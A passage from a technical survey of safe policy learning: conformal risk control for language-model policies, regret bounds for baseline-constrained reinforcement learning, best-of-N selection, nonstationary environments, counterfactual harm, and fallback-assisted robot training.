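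The safety cost was the share of "infeasible" choices. The datasets had no real constraints, so the experimenters made unusual records more likely to count as infeasible and gave infeasible records much noisier labels. With τ = 0.20, CPC kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target while the program's prediction error fell, in some cases ending up lower than without control.

The test was demanding in that the program began with only about ten calibration records, so the imaginary harmful record alone used up about 0.09 of the 0.20 allowed. But the constraint was artificial, and the noisy labels built in a benefit from avoiding infeasible records.

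The sequence-design experiment is closer to text generation. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed changes to sequences of 32 symbols, each chosen from 32 options. The task imitates protein design. A sequence scores highly if it contains four hidden patterns, but any sequence with a forbidden pair of neighbouring symbols is infeasible and has no value.

To create the baseline, Prinster and colleagues ran an evolutionary search that produced about 100,000 scored sequences. They trained the model on pairs in which one sequence improved on another, then trained it further for 20 rounds on comparisons between better and worse outputs. They chose a training method known to produce many infeasible sequences, to make control difficult.

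Without CPC, the share of infeasible outputs quickly rose above 80%. CPC let the operator limit that share by choosing τ, and the sequences still improved. Moderate control, with τ above 0.6, gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on infeasible ones.

A threshold of 0.6 permits six failures in ten. That is reasonable when a failure wastes a laboratory test but not when it injures someone, so the result does not show that strict safety limits do not reduce performance. The model was also thousands of times smaller than current language models, whose longer outputs have more extreme probability ratios.

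In a third experiment, the learner searched a two-dimensional surface for its highest point without knowing which areas were infeasible. The baseline sampled mostly from a feasible area away from the best point. Prinster and colleagues compared an existing search method with and without CPC at three levels of randomness and τ = 0.40. With CPC, the violation rate stayed well below 0.40 at every level, and the reward was similar or better. Without CPC, the violation rate exceeded 0.40, and making the search less random reduced early violations only slightly. An operator using the search method alone would have to experiment to find a safe setting, if one existed.

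### A separate test on medical answers

Prinster and colleagues also tested the cautious-to-bold search on medical question answering. GPT-3.5-Turbo had already written the answers, and GPT-4o had split them into individual claims. The method only set the minimum model confidence at which the filter kept a claim, and did not control a policy.

The loss was the fraction of the remaining claims that were false. A stricter filter can increase this fraction, so the original form of conformal risk control does not apply. For example, if an answer has one true and one false claim, removing the true one raises the fraction from 50% to 100%.

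The researchers tried 20 limits between 0.5% and 10%, using 70% of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over 25 random splits. The average fraction of false claims stayed at or below the limit in every case. The filter also kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more. These results are good evidence that the search works on real text, but they provide little evidence about the ratio cap or importance weighting, because the filter needs neither.

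### Limits of the guarantee

CPC controls cost on average over both the inputs and the possible sets of calibration records. Suppose 90% of calibration sets lead to a policy with an expected cost of 0.05 and the other 10% lead to one with an expected cost of 0.55. The average is 0.10, so the guarantee holds at τ = 0.10, but one deployment in ten would use a policy that causes harm more than half the time. With high probability, S-OPS and similar methods avoid this by keeping the expected cost of every policy they run within τ.

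The limit also applies only to the average across inputs, so a medical assistant could meet it while giving harmful answers to most questions about one rare disease.

The guarantee applies to each round and does not limit how many rounds go wrong. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) addresses a version of this problem for reward by scheduling updates to keep the expected number that make the policy worse within a set limit.

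The weights are another weak point. When all the records come from the baseline, the simple probability ratio is the right weight. In later rounds, the records come from several policies, each chosen in light of earlier results. The exact weights then require a sum over every order in which the records could have arrived, which is about 2.4 billion billion orders for 20 records. CPC instead treats the records as independent draws from a mixture of all the past policies. It also estimates the largest possible weight from a sample of outputs, which may not include the output with the largest weight. The theorem covers only exact weights, so support for these approximations has to come from experiments.

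Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, try to remedy both the average guarantee and the approximate weights. They replace the sum over orders with a table of the probability that each record occupies each place in the sequence, which they compute by repeatedly rescaling the table's rows and columns. They then calculate how far they might underestimate the risk of any candidate policy, add this allowance to every estimate, and consider only the policies that remain within the limit. Because the allowance covers all the candidates at once, choosing among them afterwards does not introduce selection bias.

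Guo and colleagues guarantee that each chosen policy exceeds the threshold with probability at most δ, but only in the limit as the number of rounds grows. The guarantee therefore gives no firm protection in the first rounds, when the learner has the fewest records. The new weights are also approximate, although the error was small in their tests. In experiments on simple decision problems, question answering and medical claims, their method kept to the target and had lower risk than the alternatives.

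Both methods need the distribution of inputs to stay stable. If the questions people ask change, an old estimate of c₀ may no longer hold. The calibration may also fail, because importance weights correct only for the change of policy.

### Choosing how many answers to sample

CPC also requires the probability of each output, which a company using another firm's model over the internet often cannot obtain. The company can still improve the answers with best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the reference model, scores them with a second model, and returns the highest-scoring one. The reference model serves as the baseline, and setting N = 1 is the same as using the reference model alone.

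Best-of-N sampling cannot make any answer more than N times as likely as it is under the reference model, so N acts as a ratio cap. A larger N is not always better, because a large N favours the answers whose quality the scoring model overestimates most.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, show how to use past answers and their observed rewards to choose N. If an answer scores higher than a fraction F of the reference model's answers, and exact repeats are negligible, its probability ratio is about N × F^(N−1). With N = 8, an answer that beats 90% of the others becomes 3.8 times as likely, and a median answer becomes one-sixteenth as likely. The company can estimate F by drawing more answers from the reference model, without knowing any answer's probability.

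Their safe rule has three steps:

1. Reweight the recorded rewards to estimate how much each N would improve on the reference model.
2. Compute lower confidence bounds on these improvements that hold for every N at the same time.
3. Choose the N with the highest lower bound. If no bound is above zero, return to N = 1.

At the setting the researchers used, and with enough data, the chosen N is at least as good as the reference model with a probability of at least about 95%. As in Guo and colleagues' method, the bounds must hold for all the options at once, because the rule uses the same data to choose among them.

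Schweisthal and colleagues tested the rule on school-level mathematics problems, with 3,973 recorded answers and values of N up to 256. The hardest case paired a strong reference model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a weak scoring model, so every N above 1 reduced accuracy. They repeated the selection 100 times with two estimators, one using only importance weights and the other also using predicted rewards to reduce noise.

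| Selection rule | Estimator | Harmful choices | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always N = 256 | None | 100% | −1.50 points |
| Highest estimate | Weights only | 77% | −0.84 points |
| Highest estimate | Weights and predictions | 73% | −0.82 points |
| Safe rule | Weights only | 1% | 0.00 points |
| Safe rule | Weights and predictions | 14% | −0.19 points |

Picking the highest estimate failed in about three runs out of four, a clear case of selection bias. The safe rule prevented most of these failures, but with predicted rewards it still made harmful choices at almost three times the intended 5% rate, probably because there was too little relevant data at large N. At N = 256, the 3,973 records carried only about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones, too few for confidence bounds that rely on large samples.

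When the scoring model was good, caution reduced the gain in accuracy. With a weaker reference model, Gemma-2-2B, and a better scorer, setting N = 256 raised accuracy by 23.7 points. The safe rule raised it by 20.6 points with predicted rewards and 16.2 with weights alone. The weights-only estimator, which almost eliminated harmful choices in the hard case, therefore missed about a third of the available improvement.

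"Harm" in this experiment means lower accuracy, so an operator with a cost threshold would need a second test for safety cost, as with the method of Sawarni and colleagues.

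## How much reward the safety guarantee costs

A safety limit reduces reward permanently because the best safe policy usually earns less than the best unrestricted policy, however much data the learner has. It also reduces reward temporarily, while the learner is still estimating costs and has to be cautious. Regret measures only the temporary loss, because it compares the learner with the best policy that satisfies the constraint.

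In the three-action example, always playing B would earn 0.90 a round, while the best safe policy earns 0.635. The safety guarantee therefore causes a permanent loss of 0.265 a round, or 265,000 over a million rounds. A learner that starts on the baseline, which earns 0.50 a round, also has a temporary loss that starts at 0.135 a round and shrinks as it learns.

### The price of a stricter threshold

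The permanent loss of reward depends on the threshold τ. Lowering τ from 0.10 to 0.09 forces the learner to move about 6% of its rounds from B to A, which reduces reward by 0.018 a round. Below 0.08, the learner must replace plays of A with the baseline, and each further 0.01 decrease in τ reduces reward by 0.025 a round. The loss grows faster because the learner first gives up the risks that bring the least reward.

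An operator who does not know the other policies' rewards can still use the baseline to limit this loss. Suppose τ falls by a small amount ε. Mixing the old best policy with the baseline, at a baseline weight of ε/d, lowers the expected cost enough to meet the new threshold. The mixture gives up a fraction ε/d of the best policy's advantage over the baseline. In the example, that is 0.01/0.06 of 0.135, or 0.023 a round, slightly more than the true loss of 0.018. If the margin d were only 0.01, the mixture would give up the whole advantage.

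### Why a small margin slows learning

Uncertainty has the same effect as a stricter threshold. If a candidate's pessimistic cost exceeds τ by e, the mixing rule runs the baseline e/d times for each run of the candidate. The excess e shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of candidate episodes.

If e is exactly 1/√n after n candidate episodes, then over a million episodes the learner runs the baseline about 33,000 times with a margin of 0.06 and about 180,000 times with a margin of 0.01. The number of baseline episodes, and therefore the regret, grows roughly as √T/d, where T is the total number of episodes and d is the margin.

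Stradi and colleagues first proved a weaker bound for S-OPS, proportional to √T/d² for margins below 1. They summed every candidate's excess and divided by the lowest probability with which a candidate might run. Zuo and Stradi instead weighted each candidate's excess by its own probability of running. A candidate that rarely runs yields little data but also adds little to the weighted sum. The new analysis reduced the bound to √T/d without changing the algorithm.

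Pacchiano and colleagues observed the effect of the margin in a simulation with four actions. The safe action had a cost of 0 and a reward of 0.1, while the most rewarding action had a cost of 0.2 and a reward of 0.7. They lowered the cost threshold in stages to 0.2, and regret rose each time. The most rewarding action stayed within the threshold throughout, so the whole increase in regret was temporary.

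### How extra optimism makes up for a small safe set

OPLB picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward from its estimated safe set. Without a safety limit, the chosen policy's optimistic reward would be at least the best policy's true reward, so the regret in each round would be at most the error in the chosen policy's optimistic estimate. Over T rounds, these errors add up to a multiple of √T.

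With a limit, the first step can fail. The best safe policy often lies exactly at the threshold, so its pessimistic cost is above τ and the estimated safe set excludes it. Pacchiano and colleagues repair the proof with a mixture that the algorithm never has to compute:

1. Let r* be the best safe policy's reward and u the allowance for error in its cost. The estimated cost may be u too high, and the pessimistic cost adds another u, so it is at most τ + 2u.
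2. Mix this policy with the baseline until the pessimistic cost equals τ. The best policy's share of the mixture is then at least d/(d + 2u).
3. This mixture belongs to the estimated safe set, so the policy that OPLB chooses has at least as high an optimistic reward.
4. Suppose OPLB multiplies its allowance for error in reward by a factor m. Even if the baseline earns nothing, the mixture's optimistic reward is at least d/(d + 2u) × (r* + (m − 1)u).
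5. This is at least r* whenever m ≥ 1 + 2r*/d. Rewards are at most 1, so m = 1 + 2/d is always enough.

The chosen policy's optimistic reward is therefore at least r* again, and the rest of the usual proof applies. But the errors are larger by a factor of about 2/d, so the regret bound is proportional to D√T/d, where D is the number of features.

If u = 0.03 in the three-action example, the best policy makes up half of the mixture, which earns 0.5675, or 0.0675 less than the best policy alone. Counting the baseline's reward r₀, the factor needed to cover this shortfall is 1 + 2(r* − r₀)/d, or 5.5. The learner does not know r*, so the 2024 version of OPLB, from Pacchiano and colleagues, replaces it with 1, and the regret in that version scales with (1 − r₀)/d.

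Liu and colleagues extended the argument to multi-step processes with their algorithm OptPess-LP. In these processes the learner must also estimate transitions, and at first even the baseline may look unsafe in its model. OptPess-LP therefore runs only the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost is below the midpoint between c₀ and τ. This takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/d² when d is below 1, which adds a second term to the regret.

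That opening phase can last longer than the whole run. With four states, two actions, three steps, a margin of 0.3 and a 1% failure probability, the formula requires about 1.7 million baseline episodes, so a learner with a million episodes would never leave the baseline. This probably explains why OptPess-LP never left it in Li and colleagues' experiments.

### From √T/d to √T/ρ + 1/(dρ)

The table compares regret bounds for five algorithms that, with high probability, satisfy the constraint in every episode. It assumes margins below 1 and omits constants, logarithms, and factors that depend on the numbers of features, states, actions and steps. The last column uses d = 0.01, ρ = 0.10 and T = 1,000,000. The DOPE+ entry comes from *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024).

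| Algorithm | Setting | What the operator supplies | Regret bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPLB | One step, linear rewards and costs | Safe action and its cost | √T/d | 100,000 |
| OptPess-LP | Many steps | Safe policy and its cost | √T/d + 1/d² | 110,000 |
| DOPE+ | Many steps | Safe policy and its cost | √T/d + 1/d² | 110,000 |
| S-OPS, original analysis | Many steps, rewards may change arbitrarily | Safe policy and its exact cost | √T/d² | 10,000,000 |
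| S-OPS, 2026 analysis | Same | Safe policy and an upper bound on its cost | √T/d | 100,000 |
| MA-OPS | Same | Same | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 11,000 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each episode has one step, no learner can lose more than a million here, so the original bound for S-OPS gives no information. MA-OPS has the lowest bound because it first finds a fallback with a margin of at least ρ/2. The search accounts for 1,000 of the 11,000, and the rest comes from learning with the better fallback.

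DOPE+ improves on OptPess-LP in the factors that the table leaves out. Its main term is smaller by a factor of √(HS), where H is the number of steps and S the number of states, or about 14 for 10 steps and 20 states. Its predecessor, DOPE, had already removed part of the dependence on the number of states. *DOPE* (2021) explains that optimism about transitions makes the proof harder, because the best policy may fail the pessimistic cost test even in the true environment.

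The main term of the MA-OPS bound has an extra factor of √H compared with DOPE+, where H is the episode length. With 100 steps per episode, this term is lower than DOPE+'s only if ρ is more than ten times d. However, MA-OPS allows rewards to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next.

### Why no algorithm that is always safe can do better

In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi proved a lower bound that matches MA-OPS's regret bound in T, d and ρ, up to logarithmic factors. Any algorithm that is safe in every episode with high probability has regret of at least a constant times √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) on some problem. Their proof uses only problems with one state, one step and three actions, and requires ρ to be at most 1/8 and the run to last at least 1/(dρ) episodes. They prove each term using a separate pair of nearly indistinguishable problems.

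For the first term, consider two environments that differ only in the cost of the most rewarding action. This cost is exactly τ in the first environment and about 1/√T higher in the second, a difference too small to detect reliably in T episodes. To be safe in the second environment, the learner must offset the excess by sometimes choosing safer actions with lower reward. The safest action's cost is ρ below τ, so the learner must choose it in about 1/(ρ√T) of the episodes. Because the learner cannot reliably distinguish the environments, it must do the same in the first, where it loses reward unnecessarily. With T = 1,000,000 and ρ = 0.10, the excess is about 0.001, and the learner must choose the safest action in about 1% of the episodes, or 10,000.

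The second term comes from two rewarding actions whose costs are swapped between the two environments. In each environment, one action is safe with a margin of ρ and the other is unsafe. Until the learner identifies the safe action, any policy that is safe in both environments can play these two actions with a total probability of at most about d/ρ. Telling the costs apart takes about 1/ρ² plays, so the learner needs about 1/(dρ) episodes and plays the baseline in most of them. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.10, it needs about 100 plays but can make them in only 10% of episodes, so it needs about 1,000 episodes.

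Earlier lower bounds covered only parts of this result. In 2020, Pacchiano and colleagues showed that, for fixed reward distributions, regret must grow at least as fast as the larger of √T and 1/d². They set d equal to ρ to derive the margin term, so they could not determine whether a small d still matters when a safer policy exists. Zuo and Stradi show that it does, but only for a limited time.

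These are worst-case results, and regret may be much lower on an easier problem. The match also excludes the dependence on the numbers of states, actions and steps, which may still be improvable.

### Why a limit on reward costs less

StepMix, Li and colleagues' algorithm for keeping reward close to the baseline's, has a different kind of regret bound. Let κ be the reward the learner may give up relative to the baseline, and let Δ₀ be the baseline's shortfall from the best policy. Ignoring factors for states, actions and steps, the regret is at most on the order of √T + Δ₀/κ², where the second term does not grow with T.

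The difference comes from where the best policy lies relative to the safety limit. With a minimum reward, it lies well inside the limit, so the constraint stops slowing learning once the optimistic policy passes the pessimistic test. With a separate safety cost, the best safe policy usually lies exactly at τ. The pessimistic estimate of its cost stays above τ as long as any uncertainty remains, so the learner has to keep some distance from that policy throughout the run. The safety limit therefore multiplies the main term by 1/d instead of adding a fixed amount.

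In the three-action example with a minimum reward of 0.45, κ is 0.05 and Δ₀ is 0.40. The fixed term is 0.40/0.05² = 160, and the bound over a million rounds is about 1,160. With a separate cost and a margin of 0.05, √T/d would be 20,000 over the same number of rounds. Over 100 million rounds, the two figures become 10,160 and 200,000.

The known lower bound for the fixed term is proportional to Δ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)), which is about 18 here. The ratio of Li and colleagues' fixed term to this bound is 9 and grows as κ shrinks, although they describe their term as within a small constant factor of the best possible. The gap hardly matters in long runs, where the √T term dominates.

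A constraint on a separate cost can also stop slowing the learner if the highest-reward policy has a cost clearly below τ, because that policy eventually passes the pessimistic test too.

### What early violations buy

Some algorithms accept violations early in the run. One is OptPess-PrimalDual, a version of OptPess-LP that takes less computation. The operator does not have to supply a safe baseline policy, but must know that some policy has an expected cost of c₀. The algorithm adjusts a penalty on cost after each episode and aims for a cost slightly below τ, by a margin that shrinks over time. Its total violation stays below a fixed limit however long the run, but the main term in its regret still grows as √T/d, no better than for OptPess-LP.

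A different group, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), use a similar approach for single-step decisions in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*. Their algorithm keeps a running total of cost above the threshold and adds a small extra amount each round, with the additions shrinking over time. It then picks the action that maximizes an optimistic reward estimate minus a penalty that grows with the total. This takes little more computation than an unconstrained bandit algorithm, whereas OPLB's search over safe policies can be intractable.

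The algorithm's regret bound is proportional to (1/ρ + D)√T for one constraint, and its total expected cost stays within the allowance after a fixed number of rounds. That number can be very large, about 26 million by the paper's formula when ρ = 0.10. The algorithm also has an advantage over OPLB because it observes the current cost of every available action before choosing one.

Both of these methods measure total violation with cancellation, whereas Stradi and colleagues count only the excesses. They proved that any algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than √T must, on some problem, have regret of at least a constant times √T/ρ. Allowing a fixed amount of violation therefore cannot remove the margin factor 1/ρ from the regret. Their algorithm SV-OPS does remove it, by always running the optimistic candidate and never mixing in a baseline. The table compares SV-OPS with MA-OPS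 and with CV-OPS, which is not given a safe policy and searches for a baseline, using the same numbers as before.

| Algorithm | Known safe policy needed | Regret bound | Bound on total violation | Example: regret, violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-OPS | No | √T | √T | 1,000, 1,000 |
| CV-OPS | No | √T/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ | 1/ρ⁴ | 110,000, 10,000 |
| MA-OPS | Yes | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 0 | 11,000, 0 |

Going by these bounds, MA-OPS earns 10,000 less reward than SV-OPS and avoids 1,000 in expected harm, so it gives up about 10 units of reward for each unit of harm avoided. SV-OPS's violations are concentrated at the start. If their total after t episodes is √t, the first 100 episodes exceed the threshold by an average of 0.10. When τ is 0.10, their average cost is therefore 0.20, twice the permitted level.

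CV-OPS looks poor in this comparison. Its violation bound does not grow with T, but at ρ = 0.10 it is lower than SV-OPS's only in runs of more than 100 million episodes. CV-OPS runs S-OPS after its search, so the sharper analysis of S-OPS would probably improve CV-OPS's regret bound, but it would not shorten the search.

### Choosing a threshold and a baseline

Raising τ increases d and ρ by the same amount, so it reduces both the permanent and the temporary loss. The next table shows this for a million rounds of the three-action example, where ρ equals d because the baseline has the lowest cost.

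| Threshold τ | Margin d | Permanent loss | Temporary loss, as √T/d | Temporary loss if the learner never leaves the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 375,000 | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.08 | 0.04 | 300,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 265,000 | 17,000 | 135,000 |
| 0.15 | 0.11 | 176,000 | 9,000 | 224,000 |

At a threshold of 0.05, the regret bound is four times what the learner would lose by staying with the baseline, so the theory doesn't guarantee that learning is worthwhile in a run of this length. The bound falls below the baseline's loss only after about 16 million rounds, compared with about 15,000 rounds at a threshold of 0.10. The permanent loss grows in proportion to T, while the temporary loss grows only with √T, so in long runs the choice of threshold matters far more than the speed of learning. An operator can use these figures to see how much reward a stricter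 limit would sacrifice, but they don't determine how much harm is acceptable.

An operator choosing between baselines should consider reward as well as margin. Pacchiano and colleagues' ratio (1 − r₀)/d is 8.3 for the original baseline and 9 for doing nothing, so the larger margin of doing nothing does not make up for its low reward. If the operator knows only that the original baseline's cost is at most 0.09, its ratio rises to 50. Measuring that cost more accurately would help far more than switching baselines.

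Searching for a safer baseline makes sense when ρ is likely to be well above d and the run is long. With d = 0.01 and a million episodes, the simplified bound falls from 100,000 to 55,000 if ρ is 0.02, and to 11,000 if ρ is 0.10.

The search appears to lose less reward under the simplified figures than under the full theorems. With five states, five actions, three steps, d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.10, including the factors for problem size delays the point at which MA-OPS's bound falls below S-OPS's until about 30 million episodes. Even then, both bounds exceed the total reward available. An operator who expects a shorter run should compare S-OPS and MA-OPS in a simulator before deciding to run the search.

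## How the method fails and how to detect it

The guarantees in the earlier sections hold only while their assumptions do. When an assumption fails, the learner usually keeps running, and its estimates may still look normal. An operator therefore needs ways to detect failure that do not depend on those estimates.

### The learner never leaves the baseline

If the confidence bounds are too wide, the candidate's pessimistic cost stays far above the threshold and the learner runs the baseline almost all the time, as OptPess-LP did in the comparison with StepMix. The learner violates no safety constraints, so the only visible sign of the failure is that the baseline weight λ stays high.

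A high λ can mean either that the learner needs more data or that the candidate is unsafe. The table compares two candidates that both have a pessimistic cost of 0.40 after 100 episodes, with c₀ = 0.04 and τ = 0.10. One has a true cost of 0.10 and a wide allowance for error, while the other has a true cost of 0.25 and a narrower allowance. Quadrupling the number of episodes halves both allowances.

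| Candidate episodes | w if true cost is 0.10 | λ | w if true cost is 0.25 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 1,600 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| 6,400 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.74 |

A slow learner and a stuck one have similar weights at first, so the operator should also log w and the number of candidate episodes. If the excess w − τ halves each time the data quadruple, the learner is slow, and a better measurement of c₀ or a fallback with a larger margin would speed it up. If the excess levels off, more data will never bring λ below 0.71, and the learner needs a different candidate.

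### The cost model is wrong

A wrong cost model can let unsafe actions into the estimated safe set. In the notification example, a linear fit estimated the added cost of action A as 0.03, but the true added cost was 0.12, for a total cost of 0.16. If the learner gave the action a pessimistic cost of 0.08, it would seem comfortably safe.

An observed cost above w is a sign of this error. Comparing costs with w reveals the error sooner than comparing them with τ. With the running test explained at the end of this section, it takes about 130 plays to show that a cost of 0.16 exceeds 0.08, and about 270 to show that it exceeds 0.10. The operator should compare the costs of new plays with the value w had when the learner chose the policy, because otherwise the bad results raise w and hide the error.

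An algorithm can also break the limit it is meant to enforce. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots using CPO with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. The four-legged Go1 robot settled at 0.96 falls per episode. Over all of training, it fell about twice as often with CPO as with PPO, which had no safety limit.

Many small updates can together move the policy into states that the cost model's data do not cover. The response is to return to the baseline policy and discard every pessimistic cost from the faulty model, including those that have not yet caused problems.

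### The environment changes

The bound c₀ applies to the conditions under which the operator measured it. Zuo and Stradi assume it remains valid throughout the run, and the calibration of Prinster and colleagues also assumes a stable environment. If costs can change arbitrarily between episodes, the guarantee is much weaker. For that case, *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) proves only that total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

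A rise in the baseline's cost can push the mixture's cost above τ even while the baseline's own cost stays below it. Suppose the learner set λ = 0.83 for a baseline cost of 0.04 and a candidate cost of 0.40. If the baseline's cost rises to 0.09, the mixture's cost rises to about 0.14. The correct weight is now 0.97, which allows the candidate in one episode in 31 instead of one in 6. A baseline cost above c₀ is therefore a warning sign, even when it is well below τ.

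Slow change can be more dangerous than fast change. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, compared two ways of testing a candidate on a simulated recommendation system whose users' interests changed over time. One test assumed a fixed environment. The other, SPIN, works as follows:

1. Reweight each past episode to estimate what the candidate and the baseline would each have earned in it.
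2. Fit a smooth curve to each policy's estimates over time and extend both curves into the future.
3. Flip the signs of the fitting errors at random, many times, to see how much the forecasts could vary.
4. Adopt the candidate only if the lower bound on its forecast reward is above the upper bound on the baseline's.

A violation here means adopting a policy that earns less than the baseline, and the target was at most 5%.

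| Speed of change | Violations, fixed environment assumed | Violations, SPIN | Improvement, fixed environment assumed | Improvement, SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Slow | 19.8% | 4.7% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Medium | 15.3% | 6.4% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Fast | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Fast change made the estimates so noisy that the simpler test usually kept the baseline, which reduced its violations. Under slow change, the test wrongly judged new policies to be safe with high confidence. SPIN came close to the target, but it assumes that performance changes smoothly, so it would fail if a sensor broke or the users changed suddenly.

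Changes in the inputs are a poor guide to harm. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) took a model that predicts income from survey data and moved it from California to Washington, DC, and South Dakota. The inputs shifted by similar amounts in both places, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. A shift in inputs is therefore a reason to check more episodes for harm, but it doesn't prove that the policy has become unsafe.

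Once the operator confirms a change, they measure c₀ again on recent episodes and recompute λ. This may come too late if conditions keep changing. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) therefore proposes forecasting conditions such as traffic density and tightening the limits when those conditions are likely to change faster than the learner can adapt. This reduced violations in a simulated motorway-merging task, but it depends on accurate forecasts.

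### Safe on average, harmful to some

A mixture can meet the threshold even if it runs an unsafe candidate in a minority of episodes. Suppose 1,000 people each have one episode, the candidate's true cost is 0.40, and λ is 5/6.

| Policy | People | Expected harms | Risk per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 833 | 33 | 4% |
| Candidate | 167 | 67 | 40% |
| Mixture | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The mixture has an expected cost of 0.10, but a sixth of the people suffer two thirds of the harm. Everyone has the same risk before the random draw, unless the harm falls mainly on one group. The operator can detect both problems by recording costs separately for each policy and each group. A second limit, say 0.20, on the pessimistic cost of any policy that may run would exclude this candidate. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* lists stricter alternatives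 to an expected-cost limit, including limits on the probability of a violation and on the average cost of the worst outcomes.

Group averages can hide harm to individuals, because a treatment may help most patients in a group and hurt the rest. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count a person as harmed if the chosen action gives a worse outcome than a reference action would have given the same person. The harm rate in a state is the probability of such harm. The reference can be a fixed action or the baseline policy's action.

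In their example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two successive times. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but harms patients in half the cases. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and harms patients in a quarter of the cases.

Their method subtracts a penalty, proportional to the estimated harm rate, from each recorded outcome and then applies an ordinary offline learning algorithm. The difficulty lies in estimating the harm rate, because no patient receives both treatments at the same time. Li, Wu and Shi assume that the two possible outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, which gives

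harm rate = Φ((m′ − m)/√(σ² + σ′² − 2kσσ′)).

Here m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen action, m′ and σ′ are the corresponding values under the reference, Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and k is the correlation between the two outcomes. Suppose the chosen action is better by 0.5 on average and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is 36% if k = 0, 13% if k = 0.9, and zero if k = 1. Because k cannot be determined from the data, Li, Wu and Shi recommend trying a range of values.

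The method was tested on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four treatment combinations, one of which served as the reference. The ranges below cover correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Penalty of 3 | 5.32 to 5.70 | 12.2% to 13.0% |
| Penalty of 5 | 5.09 to 5.25 | 8.1% to 11.3% |
| Penalty of 7 | 4.90 to 5.10 | 6.5% to 7.7% |
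| Historical treatment | 3.35 | 38.3% |

The penalty cut the estimated harm rate by between half and three quarters and reduced the outcome by 6% to 19%. That could be a good tradeoff, but the evidence is indirect because Li, Wu and Shi estimated the harm rates with the same kind of model that they used to choose the policies. They also report the same harm rate at every correlation for the policy that ignores harm, although their formula makes the rate depend on the correlation.

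There is also a moral objection to penalising this kind of harm. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) argues that when the outcome is death, the approach will generally lead to more deaths. Suppose 50 of 100 patients die without a treatment and 40 die with it. If the treatment saves 20 people and kills 10 others, its harm rate is 10%. With a penalty above 1, the approach would reject the treatment, and ten more people would die. The same totals would arise if the treatment saved ten people and killed none, or saved 50 and killed 40. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) points out that even a perfect randomised trial can only bound such a harm rate.

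The harm rate is more useful as a warning than as the main objective. If the harm rate could be high, the operator should look for characteristics that identify the patients at risk, so that the policy can treat them differently.

### The candidate depends on being rescued

Some systems switch to the fallback policy mid-episode when the candidate policy gets close to danger. The candidate may then earn high rewards and cause little harm only because the fallback keeps taking over. S-OPS avoids this problem because it runs one policy for the whole episode.

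Rescues also distort training. PPO assumes that the current policy chose every action in the data, so it treats the fallback's actions as the candidate's own. Importance weighting cannot correct this if the fallback always takes the same action in a given state, because there is no probability density to divide by. Daneshmand and colleagues proved that the correct gradient is the expected value of

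(sum of ∇ log π(a|s) over the steps that the candidate controls) × total reward of the episode.

The term ∇ log π(*a*|*s*) is the direction of change in the candidate's parameters that makes action *a* more likely in state *s*. The fallback's actions do not depend on those parameters, so their terms drop out of the gradient. The total reward still includes rewards received while the fallback was in control, so the candidate learns from the consequences of needing it.

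SafeExplorer adds three things to this gradient. It uses the outcome of each rescue to calculate the value of the state that triggered it, trains the candidate to imitate the fallback when a rescue succeeds, and gradually enlarges the region in which the candidate has control. In simulations with ten runs per robot, training with SafeExplorer instead of PPO reduced falls during training from about 3,900 to 15 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, from 37,600 to 866 on the four-legged Ant, and from 17,458 to 830 on Go1. Its rewards matched or exceeded PPO's.

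These comparisons leave out the falls during the fallback's training. Including them for a single training run leaves a reduction of about 21-fold on HalfCheetah but only two- to threefold on the other two robots. On Ant, all ten runs of the full method reached the target reward, but at most two in ten did without the imitation of successful rescues, so the corrected gradient is not the main reason for the success there.

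The corrected gradient improves the combined performance of the candidate and fallback, so the candidate may still perform poorly on its own. Daneshmand and colleagues tested this by switching the fallback off. Their figures come from the end of training.

| Robot | Steps under fallback | Reward with fallback | Reward alone | Falls per episode alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.0% | 4,671 | 4,670 | 0.00 |
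| Ant | 0.0% | 2,906 | 2,912 | 0.12 |
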